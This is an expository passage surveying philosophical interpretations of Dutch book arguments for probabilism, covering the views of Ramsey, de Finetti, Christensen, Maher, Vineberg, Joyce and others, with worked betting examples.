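Violations of the other two axioms fit this reading less easily. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch book arguments, objects that someone who gives a single logical truth a credence below 1 is incoherent but has made only one evaluation of one proposition. She adds that someone could avoid having different evaluations by being equally confident of everything. The second example depends on rejecting the package principle, because with a credence of 0.50 in every proposition, the tickets on A and B would add up to 1.00 and the ticket on "A or B" would be worth 0.50.

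Armendt argues that an agent that undervalues a bet on a tautology gives one thing two values. For example, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it either rains or doesn't rain amounts to a gift of 1 dollar, but the agent might value the ticket at 0.90 dollars and the gift at 1 dollar. The argument is convincing when the tautology is obvious. It is less convincing when the tautology is so complicated that the agent can't recognize it, because the agent then doesn't know that the ticket amounts to a gift.

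For Hájek, the general problem is what counts as the same thing. Two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, even though tickets on them pay the same in every possible case. An agent that prices them differently may only have failed to notice the equivalence, and Hájek asks whether that is a sin of commission or of omission. He also suspects a pun on "consistent". A golfer is called consistent for playing the same way every time, and having two prices where one would do might be a lack of that kind of consistency rather than a logical fault. Hájek allows that the distinction may not matter much, because an ideally rational agent would neither contradict itself nor miss a logical equivalence.

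Prices above 1 or below 0 pose a different problem. An agent that pays 1.10 for a ticket worth at most 1 is certain to lose, but it need not have priced the ticket in two different ways. Armendt compares this to paying an unreliable arsonist to burn down one's house. He concedes that the fault may involve more than inconsistency, but he thinks the rule that prices must lie between 0 and 1 matters little, since it mostly fixes the scale on which people measure probabilities.

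### Valuations that defeat themselves

Vineberg keeps part of Ramsey's idea but drops the claim that the agent must value one thing in two ways. In her version, the agent's credences are linked to its preferences in the usual way, so it values a bet by its expected utility. If its credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets that it considers individually fair but that together must lose. Vineberg calls such a system of evaluation self-defeating. For example, an agent with credence 0.90 in a tautology considers it fair to sell for 0.90 a ticket that pays 1 if the tautology is true, although it is certain to lose 0.10 on the sale. The agent has only one valuation of the ticket, and that valuation fails by the agent's own standard of what makes a bet worth taking.

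The defect lies in the agent's own evaluations, not in their consequences, so it remains even if the agent refuses to bet or ends up with a sure gain. Anyone can construct the losing bets from the agent's credences alone, whatever goods the agent likes.

Vineberg makes only limited claims for this version. It depends on the theory of preference and utility, so the dispute over whether values add up applies to it too. It also keeps the assumption Hedden pointed out, that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, so an agent like Hedden's may find none of the losing sets acceptable. Vineberg also doubts that having a self-defeating system of evaluation is always irrational, particularly when the trouble comes from a logical truth that is hard to recognize.

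Her argument also applies only to credences the agent uses to evaluate options. She sees little reason to think that a person must value bets, or anything else, to be more confident of one proposition than of another. Someone could have incoherent credences about the distant past that never influence a choice, and a philosopher who criticized them would have to find the defect in the beliefs alone.

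## The sure loss as a sign of defective beliefs

Someone who believes that the first candidate will win the election, but denies that the first or the second will win, breaks a rule of logic. Someone who is 40 percent confident that the first will win, but only 30 percent confident that the first or the second will win, seems to make much the same mistake. The mistake is in the person's beliefs about the election, and it doesn't seem to depend on what they want or would pay for a bet.

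On the more radical depragmatized reading, the probability axioms do for degrees of belief what logical consistency does for full beliefs, and the sure loss is a way of detecting violations. But bets have prices and payoffs, so an argument that uses them needs some link between what an agent believes and what it values. Philosophers who defend this reading have tried to make that link as weak as possible.

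### Prices that cannot all be fair

In *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), Colin Howson and Peter Urbach rely on the agent's opinions about bets, not on its willingness to make them. An agent with credence 0.30 in A thinks 0.30 is the fair price for a ticket on A, meaning the price that gives neither buyer nor seller an advantage. An agent can hold this opinion even if it disapproves of gambling and refuses every ticket.

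The agent in the election example takes 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 to be fair prices for tickets on A, B and "A or B". But bets at those prices can leave one side 0.10 ahead whoever wins, and bets that guarantee one side a gain at the other's expense are not fair to both. So the three prices can't all be fair, and the agent has three opinions that can't all be true, which is what inconsistency means for full beliefs. Howson and Allan Franklin concluded in 1994 that the probability axioms "are no more than (deductive) logic". Geoffrey Hellman's *Bayes and Beyond* (1997) offers another nonpragmatic version of the argument.

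The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that credences need not match opinions about fair prices. Some people have no concept of a fair bet but can still be more confident of rain than of snow. An agent can also have a credence while knowing that the matching price is unfair. In Kennedy and Chihara's case, the agent knows that a proposition is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, so it knows that any price between 0 and 1 guarantees one side a profit. Finally, an agent can consider each of three bets fair without considering them fair together.

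### Beliefs that justify prices

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, rejects Howson and Urbach's link for a similar reason. A credence and a claim about odds are different things, so even if an agent's claims about odds contradict each other, that contradiction is not what is wrong with the agent's credences. He makes the same complaint about Ramsey's view as Skyrms and Armendt interpret it. If the fault in incoherent credences is an inconsistency in the agent's preferences, having a credence must at least partly consist in having certain preferences, and Christensen doubts that it does.

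Some philosophers of mind hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On that view, strong confidence in A might partly consist in a readiness to pay a lot for a bet that wins if A is true. Christensen replies that, by the same standard, strong confidence in A would also partly consist in its connections to other beliefs, such as strong confidence in "A or B". But a norm of coherence has a point only if people can be confident of A without being sufficiently confident of "A or B". If that connection can fail, there is no reason to think the connection between confidence and preferences can't.

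Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, adds that credences affect much more than choices. An athlete's low confidence can spoil a performance, and people become afraid as they grow more confident that a stranger is in the house. Patients often improve simply because they are confident that they are taking an effective medicine. Given these other effects, it seems arbitrary to define a credence by its effect on preferences.

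Christensen also asks us to consider agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. We can imagine a person who gradually stops caring about anything, and it doesn't seem that they would lose all their beliefs in the process. If such a person thought A more likely than "A or B", something would be wrong with their beliefs. Ramsey's defenders could say that these beliefs would lead to inconsistent preferences if the person ever acquired any preferences. Christensen finds this a strained account of what is wrong, because the person might be incapable of forming preferences, or the change that produced them might also alter the beliefs.

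He therefore proposes a link of justification. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at 2:1 odds as fair, meaning that, other things being equal, it justifies the agent in evaluating the bet as fair. The agent may not in fact evaluate the bet in this way, and may have good reasons to refuse it, such as a dislike of risk. The 1996 argument then has three steps:

1. An agent's credences sanction the matching betting odds as fair.
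2. A set of betting odds is defective if someone can work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use them to inflict a sure loss.
3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions each of the odds in a defective set, the beliefs are defective.

Credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 sanction the three election prices. A bookie can exploit those prices without knowing anything about the candidates, so the fault can't be that the agent's beliefs fit the election badly. Christensen concludes that the fault is internal to the beliefs, as a logical inconsistency would be. The third step has to specify a single set of beliefs because a bookie can also make a certain profit from two people who merely disagree. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) proposes a stricter test, on which the bets must lose under any interpretation of the claims involved.

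Christensen argues that the first step does not assume the probability axioms, even though it matches credences to odds just as expected utility theory does, because a person who knows nothing about how the probabilities of A, B and "A or B" are related can still see that 2:1 odds suit a credence of 2/3. Christensen says the argument supports the axioms by showing that they fit intuitions people have before they learn any probability theory, but does not prove that incoherent beliefs are irrational.

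### The premise Maher found missing

In *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997), Patrick Maher restated Christensen's argument mathematically and found a gap in it. Credences sanction the election prices one at a time, but the sure loss comes from three bets made together. The argument therefore needs a further premise to guarantee that incoherent beliefs sanction a bet, or a combination of bets, that is certain to lose. The premise is that if an agent's beliefs sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction the two together as fair. This is the package principle again, applied to what beliefs justify.

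In Maher's counterexample, an agent has credence 1/3 in A, 1/3 in not-A and 1 in "A or not-A", although the first two ought to add up to 1. A bookie who buys a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A for 1/3 each pays 2/3 and is certain to collect 1, so the agent loses 1/3.

But suppose that the agent judges fairness by a non-additive expectation, which can value two tickets together at more than the sum of their separate values. One such rule takes the amount that a set of tickets is guaranteed to pay and adds any possible extra, multiplied by the agent's credence that it will get the extra. A ticket on A guarantees nothing and might pay 1, so it is worth 1/3, and so is a ticket on not-A. The agent can fairly sell either for 1/3. Together the tickets guarantee 1, so they are worth 1, and selling both for 2/3 is not fair. The agent's beliefs break the additivity axiom, yet they don't sanction any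 trade that is certain to lose.

Maher thinks there is no useful way to defend the missing premise. The additivity axiom would support it, but the argument is meant to establish that axiom, so this defense is circular. The premise could also be derived from axioms of rational preference, but a representation theorem would then make the Dutch book redundant. Hájek raised the same objection to settling bets in utility. Maher recommends replacing Dutch book arguments with an argument from a representation theorem.

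Some theories of evidence recommend credences like those of the agent in the counterexample. The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed a theory on which someone with no evidence about A should have a low credence in A and in not-A, or even a credence of 0 in each, while remaining certain that one of them is true. Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are yellow and the rest are red or black in unknown proportions. On the Dempster–Shafer theory, an agent might reasonably have credence 1/3 in yellow, 0 in red, 0 in black and 2/3 in "red or black".

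A bookie could ask this agent to give away a ticket on red and a ticket on black for nothing, and to buy a ticket on "red or black" for 2/3. An agent that agreed to all three trades would lose 2/3 whatever color came up. But on the Dempster–Shafer theory, the tickets on red and black are complementary goods, like a compact disc and a compact disc player. A ticket on black is worth nothing to the agent on its own, but 2/3 if it already holds a ticket on red. The Dutch book then fails, as it did for the agent that valued the pair of election tickets at 0.70. Someone who accepts the theory has a principled reason to deny that bets that are fair individually are always fair together.

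Weatherson agrees with Maher that the depragmatized arguments beg the question against such people, but thinks Maher's alternative does too. Many people would rather bet on yellow than on red, but would rather bet on "red or black" than on "black or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first with black added as a winning color on each side, so these preferences violate the independence axiom, which Maher's argument relies on.

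Maher defends that axiom by redescribing the choice as a sequence, in which the agent first learns whether the ball is black and, if it isn't, bets on red or yellow. In the sequence the agent uses its separate credences in red and in black, while in the original choice it uses its credence in "red or black". Weatherson argues that the two descriptions have to agree only if the separate credences add up to the combined one, and a follower of Dempster–Shafer theory denies that they do.

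### Agents who value only money

Christensen's main reply to Maher in 2001 was to restrict the argument to a "simple agent", which values every unit of money equally and cares about nothing else. He used the same device in his book *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). The restriction partly answers a second objection from Maher, that Christensen had never spelled out the phrase "other things being equal". If other things are not equal, a defect in the odds might be due to them and not to the beliefs. A simple agent has no other values that could affect the odds. If its credence in a proposition is 2/3, it should regard a bet that wins 1 if the proposition is true and loses 2 if it is false as fair.

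The restriction also rules out cases like Armendt's man with 2 dollars, for whom losing one bet changes what the next dollar is worth. A simple agent values its millionth dollar as much as its first, so the payoffs of its bets don't affect each other's value. Christensen concludes that a simple agent's beliefs are defective if they sanction each of the odds in a set that allows a sure loss.

Christensen also points out that his argument doesn't use Maher's extra premise, because it counts beliefs as defective if they sanction a defective set of odds, whether or not they sanction the bets as a package. He recognizes that a critic can still say that a simple agent with credence 1/3 in A and 1/3 in not-A has nothing wrong with its beliefs, even though the odds they sanction allow a sure loss. He answers that when the odds don't fit together, the beliefs behind them don't either, and that people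 with no opinion about the additivity axiom would find this plausible.

That may well be true of people who have no opinion about additivity, but it gives followers of Dempster–Shafer theory no reason to change their minds. The tickets on red and black are worth more together because of the agent's credences, not its desires, so assuming simple values doesn't help. An agent who cares only about money, and values every unit of it equally, can still regard the pair as worth 2/3 and each ticket alone as worth nothing.

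### Whether preference is only hidden

No simple agents exist, so Christensen must extend the result to other agents. He argues that the simple agent's odds only make the fault easy to see. The agent's values are unusual, but there is no reason to think they cause the fault, so other agents with the same credences have it too, including any that have no preferences and evaluate nothing. Schwarz's argument about agent Y, who cares only about the money from the bet in front of it, has the same structure.

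In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vineberg replies that Christensen has "merely submerged" the pragmatic side of the argument. Beliefs justify a price only in combination with preferences, as Christensen accepts. For someone who prefers roast duck to boiled turnips, believing that a coin is fair does not justify risking a duck to win a turnip. The argument therefore shows that a combination of credences and preferences is defective, but it leaves open whether the same credences would be unobjectionable in combination with other preferences.

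Her point gains force because the argument also uses a rule that turns credences into prices, and the fault might lie in applying that rule to incoherent credences. The simple agent's desires seem a less likely source of the trouble, since valuing money steadily seems harmless. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, develop the possibility that the rule is at fault, which Hedden had raised. They call a bet fair if the agent's expected gain from it is zero. As with Cináed, the resulting prices can add up to 1 when the credences don't. The agent in Maher's counterexample would price the tickets on A and not-A at 1/2 each, and no bookie could make a Dutch book from those prices.

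Pruss (2019) makes a similar observation about a coin. If an agent with credence 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails" values bets in this way, it will favor exactly the same bets as someone with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails.

Wroński and Godziszewski prove that an incoherent agent escapes in this way whenever its fair prices obey the probability axioms. They calculate the fair price for a proposition by dividing the agent's credence in the proposition by the sum of the agent's credences in the proposition and its negation. For example, an agent whose credences are all twice those of a coherent agent, so that it gives tautologies a credence of 2, has coherent prices.

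Many incoherent agents don't escape a sure loss. Suppose that, for each of three candidates, someone has credence 1/3 that the candidate will win, and for each pair, credence 1/2 that the winner will be one of the two. By the same calculation, the fair price is 0.40 for a ticket on each candidate and 0.60 for a ticket on a pair. A bookie can sell the agent tickets on the first and second candidates for a total of 0.80 and buy a ticket on "the first or the second" for 0.60, for a certain profit of 0.20.

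Christensen's argument therefore depends heavily on its first step. If even incoherent credences sanction the matching odds, every violation of the axioms leads to a defective set of odds. If credences instead sanction whatever odds make the expected gain zero, some violations don't. Christensen considers the first step a very plausible normative judgment, but someone with credence 1/3 in each side of a question can reasonably ask why they should sell a ticket on either side for 1/3 when they are equally confident in both.

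Christensen accepts that critics will find contestable assumptions in his argument. He says that neither it nor the argument from representation theorems comes close to a knockdown argument for the probability axioms. He claims only to give the axioms intuitive support that doesn't beg the question, which he thinks may be the best anyone can hope for with such basic principles. Maher's objection doesn't refute this modest claim, but it does show that the argument offers least to people who have thought about additivity and rejected it.

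### Judging beliefs by their accuracy

If the fault is in the beliefs alone, it should be possible to show this without mentioning bets. Joyce did so in 1998, building on work by Roger Rosenkrantz. His premise is that credences should be accurate, which means high in truths and low in falsehoods. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between each credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and add up the results. Pettigrew's Cináed, with credence 0.60 in rain and 0.20 in no rain, scores 0.20 if it rains and 1.00 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would score 0.18 or 0.98, which is more accurate either way. On this measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is certain to be more accurate, and no coherent set has such a rival. The argument needs no bookie, price or package principle, and it applies to believers with no preferences.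 But it depends on the measure of inaccuracy. If one adds up the distances without squaring them, Cináed's credences and the coherent pair both score 0.60 if it rains and 1.40 if it doesn't, and no coherent pair is more accurate than his in both cases.

The accuracy argument and the Dutch book argument can also support the same change in credences. If Cináed moves from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.70 and 0.30, his credences become more accurate, and a bookie can no longer buy tickets on rain and no rain from him for 0.80 in total and collect 1. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel shows that any incoherent credences can be moved toward coherence in a way that is certain to make them both more accurate and less exploitable. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* accepts Staffel's measures of accuracy but rejects exploitability as a measure of practical value, arguing that credences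 are useful because they recommend actions that produce as much utility as possible.

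## Betting prices as the definition of degrees of belief

In the arguments so far, credences and betting prices are distinct, so a premise must connect them. Critics have repeatedly attacked that premise. Hedden's agent prices tickets by expected value instead of by credence, and Kennedy and Chihara's agent does better to post a price that differs from its credence. Operationalists need no such premise, because they define an agent's credence in a proposition as the price the agent would post for a ticket on it under the right conditions.

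The reading comes from de Finetti, who took operationalism from physics. This view, which the physicist Percy Bridgman made famous, is that a quantity has meaning only through the procedure for measuring it. Einstein, for example, had defined simultaneity for distant events by describing how to check it with clocks and light signals. De Finetti wanted a definition of this kind for probability. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen quotes him dismissing the alternative as "verbal diarrhoea".

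### Naming a price without knowing the side

In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes how a psychologist, Ms A, would measure Mr B's credence that it will rain tomorrow. Mr B first names a betting quotient. Ms A then chooses the size of the stake and whether he buys or sells the ticket, as the opponent does in forced betting. That quotient counts as his credence.

Gillies compares Mr B to a share dealer. The dealer will quote a low price to a customer who says he wants to sell and a high price to one who says he wants to buy. If he doesn't know which the customer wants, he has to quote what he thinks the share is worth. Similarly, if Mr B has a credence of 0.30 but names a price of 0.40, he expects to lose 0.10 per unit of stake if Ms A makes him buy and to gain 0.10 if she makes him sell. If he names 0.30, he expects to break even either way.

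An honest price is therefore the only one that protects Mr B from an expected loss whichever side she picks, but it isn't always the most profitable. If he thinks she is equally likely to pick either side, his expected gain is zero at every price. If he knows that she is 60 percent confident of rain, he can name 0.55. She will probably want to buy, and he expects to gain 0.25 on each ticket he sells her, compared with nothing at his honest price of 0.30.

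According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti came to share this worry. In his later work he replaced the bookie with a penalty, a variant of the Brier score for judging forecasts. The person states a number x and receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. For someone with credence p, the expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals p(1 − p) + (x − p)². This is smallest when x = p, so the person minimizes the expected penalty by stating their actual credence. With a credence of 0.30, for example, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.30, 0.25 for stating 0.50 and 0.30 for stating 0.

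Squaring the distance from the truth is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, someone with a credence of 0.30 who stated x would expect a penalty of 0.30 + 0.40x, and would do best to state 0. They would expect to lose the same amount to an opponent who already knew the answer and always picked the winning side, which is why Kennedy and Chihara's agent did better to post 1 than 0.70.

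Incoherence also guarantees an avoidable loss under the penalty. Someone who states 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 for A, B and "A or B" in the election example pays a total of 0.67 whoever wins, while someone who states 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 pays about 0.667. The saving is tiny, but it is guaranteed and doesn't depend on a bookie. Joyce's measure of inaccuracy uses the same sum of squares, but in de Finetti's scheme people pay the sum, which gives them a reason to reveal their opinions.

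### Ramsey's scale of value

Ramsey also measured belief through choices, but he thought betting for money was only a rough method. He briefly considered a "psychogalvanometer", an imaginary instrument that would register the strength of a belief directly. He rejected the feeling of conviction as a measure because people often feel nothing about the things they believe most firmly. Gillies gives the example of someone who cuts a slice of bread without worrying that it might be poisonous. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it.

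Money bets measure degrees of belief inexactly because people may enjoy or dislike gambling, and because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. To avoid these problems, Ramsey first constructed a scale of value and then used it to measure belief.

1. Find a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the agent prefers a pear to an apple, but is indifferent between getting a pear on heads and an apple on tails, and getting an apple on heads and a pear on tails. Its credence in heads must then be 1/2.
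2. Find something the agent likes exactly as much as either of these gambles, such as a quince. The quince is halfway in value between the apple and the pear. If the apple has value 0 and the pear has value 1, the quince has value 0.5. Repeating this step gives values to other goods.
3. Offer the agent a gamble that yields a pear if A is true and an apple otherwise. If the agent likes this gamble exactly as much as a good with value 0.30, its credence in A is 0.30.

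In general, the agent's credence in A is the difference in value between the gamble and the worse prize, divided by the difference in value between the two prizes. The formula assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Like the standard Dutch book argument, it also assumes that the agent's credences in A and not-A add up to 1.

Gillies prefers to define degrees of belief by bets in money rather than utility. He doubts that anyone can compare the value of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading, and he regards Ramsey's suggestion of ranking all possible courses of the world as pure fantasy. Small bets on tomorrow's weather are at least possible, and he thinks a psychologist could usually find stakes that are neither ruinous nor trivial. De Finetti had his students post betting quotients on Italian football matches and invited the porter, who knew more about football than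 anyone else there and nearly always did best.

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) emphasizes that Ramsey regarded beliefs as causes of preferences, and so as separate from them. Ramsey clearly allowed that people could have incoherent beliefs, but he never explained how to measure the beliefs of someone whose preferences break his axioms.

### Whether incoherent prices measure anything

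If someone posts prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 in the election example, an operationalist could conclude that the prices don't measure anything and that the person has no credences about the election. Similarly, if a balance shows that one stone is heavier than another, the second is heavier than a third, and the third is heavier than the first, we conclude that the balance isn't measuring weight, not that the stones have inconsistent weights.

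On this view, incoherent credences are impossible, so no one could violate a norm requiring coherent ones. The Dutch book theorem then gives a condition that betting prices must meet to count as credences, rather than a norm for believers. The person would still lose 0.10 to a hostile bookie and might have good reason to change the prices, but the reason would be the one given on the pragmatic reading, to avoid losing money.

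Alternatively, an operationalist could define each credence separately, by its own price. The person then does have credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, and a norm could condemn them. But the definition doesn't explain what is wrong with them, so the explanation has to come from the loss or from the double valuation that Ramsey and Skyrms describe. The definition removes the need to argue that credences match prices, but it also makes it impossible to misreport a credence. If Mr B names 0.55 to take advantage of Ms A, his credence in rain is 0.55 by definition.

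According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti himself identified credences with betting quotients and called those open to a Dutch book incoherent, which assumes that people can have incoherent credences. But he reserved the word "probability" for coherent degrees of expectation. On this usage, the prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 express opinions that aren't probabilities, and the person who holds them ought to revise them. Berkovitz adds that de Finetti also wanted opinions to come from careful inductive reasoning, a requirement that a definition in terms of prices would leave out.

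The procedure also limits what people can have probabilities about. If nobody can find out whether a proposition is true, bets on it never pay out, so incoherent prices never cost anyone anything. De Finetti therefore assigned probabilities only to verifiable events, though he admitted that verifiability was a vague notion. This restriction rules out probabilities for what a particular Neanderthal dreamed on a particular night. Yet someone who is more confident that the dream was about a bear than that it was about a bear or a wolf seems to be making the same mistake as someone with similarly incoherent opinions about an election.

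Scholars disagree about whether de Finetti meant to define credences by prices. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) considered it obvious that bets reveal a person's probabilities, which implies that the probabilities already exist. He had written earlier that mathematicians did not invent the psychological concept of probability. Berkovitz notes that by an "operational definition" de Finetti meant one that allows measurement, and that he described opinions as things we can't observe directly but can test through decisions. His move from bets to penalties also makes more sense if he was changing how he measured credences rather than what he meant by them.

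Berkovitz also argues that one procedure can't both define a quantity and measure it, because a measurement can be wrong. If the standard rod in Paris defines the metre, nobody can discover that the rod is not a metre long. De Finetti worried that bets might misrepresent people's opinions, which would be impossible if the bets defined them. However, in his 1974 book he described a person's probability as the value that a scheme of decisions reveals "by definition". In the book's preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reproduces in part, he calls his view reductionist only "in a methodological sense".

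If betting prices only measure credences rather than define them, incoherent prices can accurately reflect a defect in the credences themselves, and a norm against incoherence can apply to those credences. But the prices can also misrepresent the credences.

### Bets that disturb what they measure

Ramsey noticed that offering someone a bet may change their opinion, just as an electric charge used to measure a field may disturb it. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) develops this into a general objection to defining degrees of belief by betting prices. Someone confident of falling asleep tonight might lie awake if they had money on it. An offer to bet can also be evidence about the outcome, because the person making it may know something.

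Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that the highest price an agent will pay for a ticket on A is roughly its credence that A would be true if it made the bet, supposing it has the opportunity to bet. This price can differ from the agent's credence in A. The two are certain to agree only if neither the bet nor the opportunity to bet makes a difference to A.

Bets on one's own actions cause a further problem, which Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977. Suppose an agent values staying at home 5 units more than going out, and can buy a ticket on "I will go out" at a betting quotient of 0.30. If the ticket pays 100, the agent should buy it and go out, for a gain of 70. If the ticket pays 1, the gain of 0.70 is too small to make up for going out. The agent has no single betting quotient for the proposition, so by the operationalist definition it has no credence in it.

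Some operationalists accept this result for actions the agent is currently deciding on. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that it would extend to all the agent's future actions, and people surely have opinions about what they will do next year.

One defence is that an agent may have a disposition that disappears whenever someone tests it. A wire can be disposed to conduct electricity even though a circuit breaker would cut it off if anything touched it. Similarly, an agent may be disposed to bet at 0.30 even though any actual offer would change its mind. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive but doubt that a disposition could be subject to such widespread interference. They also don't think appealing to idealized agents helps, since bets were introduced to make credences observable, and nobody can observe an idealized agent.

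Richard Jeffrey compared betting quotients, as a measure of credences, to thermometers, which are reliable only within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that there is no corresponding range of propositions, because an offer to bet on any proposition might be evidence about it. This seems too pessimistic, since the limits could apply to the circumstances of the bet instead of its subject. For example, if a computer picks propositions and sides at random, its offers are not evidence about the propositions. Bets on the bettor's own sleep or actions would still be unreliable measures of credence.

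Ms A's freedom to choose a side can distort the price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson imagine a bookie who insists that the agent agree to a bet before learning which side the agent will be on. The offer doesn't change the agent's credence but makes the agent suspect that the bookie knows more, so the agent refuses the odds that match its credence. De Finetti's penalty avoids this because nobody picks a side, but it doesn't help with a forecast about falling asleep, since the forecaster still has something at stake.

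Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb (2006) describe a case in which price and credence differ even though the offer carries no information. Someone will offer you a bet on a fair coin however it lands, but if it lands heads, all the money involved will be fake. Your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But you shouldn't pay anything for a ticket on heads, since you would lose real money if the coin lands tails and gain only fake money if it lands heads. For a ticket on tails, any price up to 1 would be acceptable, since you would lose only fake money if the coin lands heads. Your prices would be 0 and 1, which are coherent but far from your credences.

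Ramsey's method avoids this problem if the prizes are worth the same to the agent whether or not the proposition is true. Money often doesn't meet this condition. A homeowner who is 1 percent confident of a fire may pay 0.02 per unit of insurance, because money would be worth more to them after a fire. But the investigator must already know a lot about the agent's values to find suitable prizes, so the test loses the simplicity that made betting attractive.

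### Belief without preferences

Christensen objects that if a belief can fail to produce the right other beliefs, it can also fail to produce the right preferences. This objection is especially awkward for operationalists who want coherence to be a norm, because it must be possible to break a norm. Christensen still accepts that preferences can be a reliable way to measure beliefs.

Elliott thinks preferences have a special role because they explain why the strength of a belief can be a number. On Ramsey's scale, a credence of 0.30 puts the value of a gamble three tenths of the way from the worse prize to the better one. The link between belief in A and belief in "A or B" only requires that the first not be stronger than the second. This is a good reason to treat a belief's links to preferences differently from its links to other beliefs when explaining the numbers, but it doesn't show that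 everyone with a credence of 0.30 has the matching preference.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent among all things, so no bet appeals to him more than another. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, no account can tie credences to preferences by definition. They conclude that degree of belief should be a basic concept.

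An agent's actual preferences are not always enough to determine its credences, because standard decision theories allow agents to share all their preferences while having different credences. For this reason, Elliott doesn't think we can solve the underlying problem raised by a monk who has credences but no preferences by replying that even a monk would prefer not to be kicked in the shins.

Elliott's solution is to ask what the agents would prefer if their desires were different. Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, have credences of 0.99 and 0.50 that the mountain is Everest. Neither will pay anything for a bet on it. But if both came to want money while their beliefs stayed the same, Zee would pay up to 0.99 and Zed only 0.50. Elliott compares this to studying a robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An investigator could keep the belief compartment in one state,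 vary the desire compartment, and work out which credences that belief state represents.

A credence can instead be defined as an internal state, which the investigator identifies by the behavior it would produce in combination with various desires. This answers Eriksson and Hájek's claim that the monk refutes every account linking credences to preferences, but it gives up the simple definition in terms of posted prices. Whether the state can be incoherent depends on the decision theory the investigator uses to interpret it. If the theory allows only probability functions, every agent it fits will have coherent credences, and it may not fit a badly incoherent agent at all.

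### Prices as evidence of belief

If prices are only evidence of credences, incoherent prices can have several explanations. Someone who posts 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 may have incoherent credences, but they may also have guessed which side the bookie would take, suspected that he had inside information, or valued two tickets differently together than apart. An investigator has to rule out the other explanations before attributing the incoherence to the person's beliefs, and the same goes for probabilities elicited from a language model. Coherent prices do not guarantee coherent credences either. Pruss's agent, for example, has incoherent credences about a coin but prices its tickets coherently.

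The Dutch book theorem is unaffected, because it is about betting quotients, whatever they measure. But an argument that credences should be coherent again needs a premise about how credences ought to guide prices, such as Christensen's claim that a credence justifies the matching odds. Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest understanding beliefs by their two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behavior. Since acting under uncertainty is always a kind of betting, beliefs and bets are conceptually connected, but this doesn't make a credence equal to a price.

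Berkovitz finds a norm in de Finetti's work that doesn't depend on defining credences by prices. On his interpretation, probabilities are instruments for managing uncertainty, and incoherent expectations are poor instruments. He therefore rejects the complaint that Dutch book arguments give only practical reasons for coherence. An instrumentalist judges beliefs by how well they help manage uncertainty, so the complaint begs the question by assuming a separate epistemic standard. But the Zen monk has no use for such an instrument. If his credences were incoherent, an instrumentalist would find it as hard to say what was wrong with them as Ramsey's defenders do with Christensen's believer who has stopped caring about anything.

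## Whether the lack of a bookie defeats the argument

Most people with incoherent credences never lose money to a Dutch book. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen remarks that no clever bookie both knows his degrees of belief and can compel him to bet. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, quotes David Lewis as saying "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Skyrms lists Hilary Putnam, Henry Kyburg and Clark Glymour among those who raised this worry between 1975 and 1980.

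If incoherence is bad because it exposes an agent to loss, it seems not to be bad for an agent in no danger of loss. The danger may be missing because there is no bookie, because the agent can refuse the bookie's bets, or because the bookie would need a proof that nobody has in order to exploit the agent. Even an agent in some danger may be better off accepting it than becoming coherent. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

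### Unlikely bookies and refusable bets

How much a danger should matter to an agent depends on how likely and how serious it is. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to that of a painful death in Venice. Only a traveler who goes to Venice can die there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. Suppose the agent with election prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 trades tickets that pay 1,000 dollars, so that a hostile bookie can take 100 dollars from it. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting such a bookie this year, its expected loss is 1 cent.

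A pragmatist can't make the danger of exploitation seem greater by insisting that rational agents expect bookies, because an agent can obey every probability axiom while being almost certain that there are no bookies nearby.

A bookie who doesn't know the agent's prices poses little threat, because he is as likely to give the agent a sure gain as a sure loss. Suppose he trades one ticket on each of A, B and "A or B", and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to buy or sell. Of the eight possible combinations, one costs the agent 0.10 for certain, another gives it 0.10 for certain, and the other six could end in a gain or a loss.

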